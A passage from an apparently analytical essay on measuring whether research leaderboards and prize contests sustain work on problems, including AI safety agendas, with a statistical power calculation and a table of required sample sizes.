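*Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) looked at accepted papers from five leading conferences in machine learning and computer vision. The share with public code fell at all five in 2025, and at two of them the decline had begun in 2023. If researchers were sharing less code anyway, a drop in artifact reuse after July 2025 might have nothing to do with the website.

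An outcome that can be measured sooner might suit this closure better. Of the papers Ritzert analysed, 67.1 percent reported a significantly worse score for at least one method than an earlier paper had. The rates were lower for a group of datasets with its own maintained leaderboard. If a central ranking helps researchers find the right scores to beat, such errors should have become more common after the closure, mainly on benchmarks without their own ranking. An increase would be evidence about how rankings make results comparable, but it wouldn't show that they keep anyone working on a problem.

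### How many problems a study would need

Suppose a researcher with a good design compares the average logarithm of the number of later papers in two equal groups. Logarithms make a doubling count the same for a small problem as for a large one. Zero has no logarithm, so if some problems have no later papers, the researcher would have to add a small number to every count or use a model made for counts. The number of problems the study needs depends on how much paper counts vary within a group. Assume the logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.2. If the typical problem gets 5 papers, about two thirds of problems get between 1.5 and 17.

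The usual aim is 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. At the conventional 5 percent level of significance, the number needed to detect a doubling is:

problems per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.2² / (ln 2)² ≈ 47

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Other assumptions give very different numbers:

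| Standard deviation of the logarithm | 40% more papers | Twice as many | Three times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 68 | 16 | 6 |
| 1.2 | 200 | 47 | 19 |
| 1.5 | 312 | 74 | 29 |

The 40 percent column matches the growth Jin and colleagues found for prizewinning topics after ten years. An effect of that size would be worth having, but a study of safety problems would almost certainly fail to detect it.

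The value of 1.2 is a guess, but the 2025 review allows a rough check. Arb Research counts the outputs of each of 74 agendas, from 2 for the smallest to 57 for red-teaming, in which researchers try to make models misbehave. The logarithms of these counts have a standard deviation of about 0.7, which would reduce the requirement to 16 problems per group. That is probably too few, because the editors split large agendas and merged small ones, which makes the sizes more alike, and moved agendas with no output out of the main list.

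Two groups of 47 would require 94 problems, more than the total of 74 agendas. Essay contest problems are even scarcer. There seems to be no complete list of safety contests, but the three essay contests described above (the AI Alignment Prize, the ELK prize and the AI Alignment Awards) posed only three specific problems between them, because the AI Alignment Prize accepted work on any part of alignment. With three essay problems and an unlimited number of leaderboard problems, a study could reliably detect only differences of about sevenfold or more, and the formula understates the detectable difference for groups that small. To reliably detect a twofold difference, the study would need at least 24 essay problems, however many leaderboard problems it had.

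Records of earlier activity would reduce the number of problems needed, as well as helping with selection. If the logarithm of papers before launch has a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of papers afterwards, adjusting for it removes 64 percent of the variance and cuts the required number per group from 47 to 17. A funder that randomly assigned ten problems a year would have enough after four rounds, and would then wait another four years for the last results. Several funders could finish sooner by pooling their problems, if they agreed on the outcome measure before they started.
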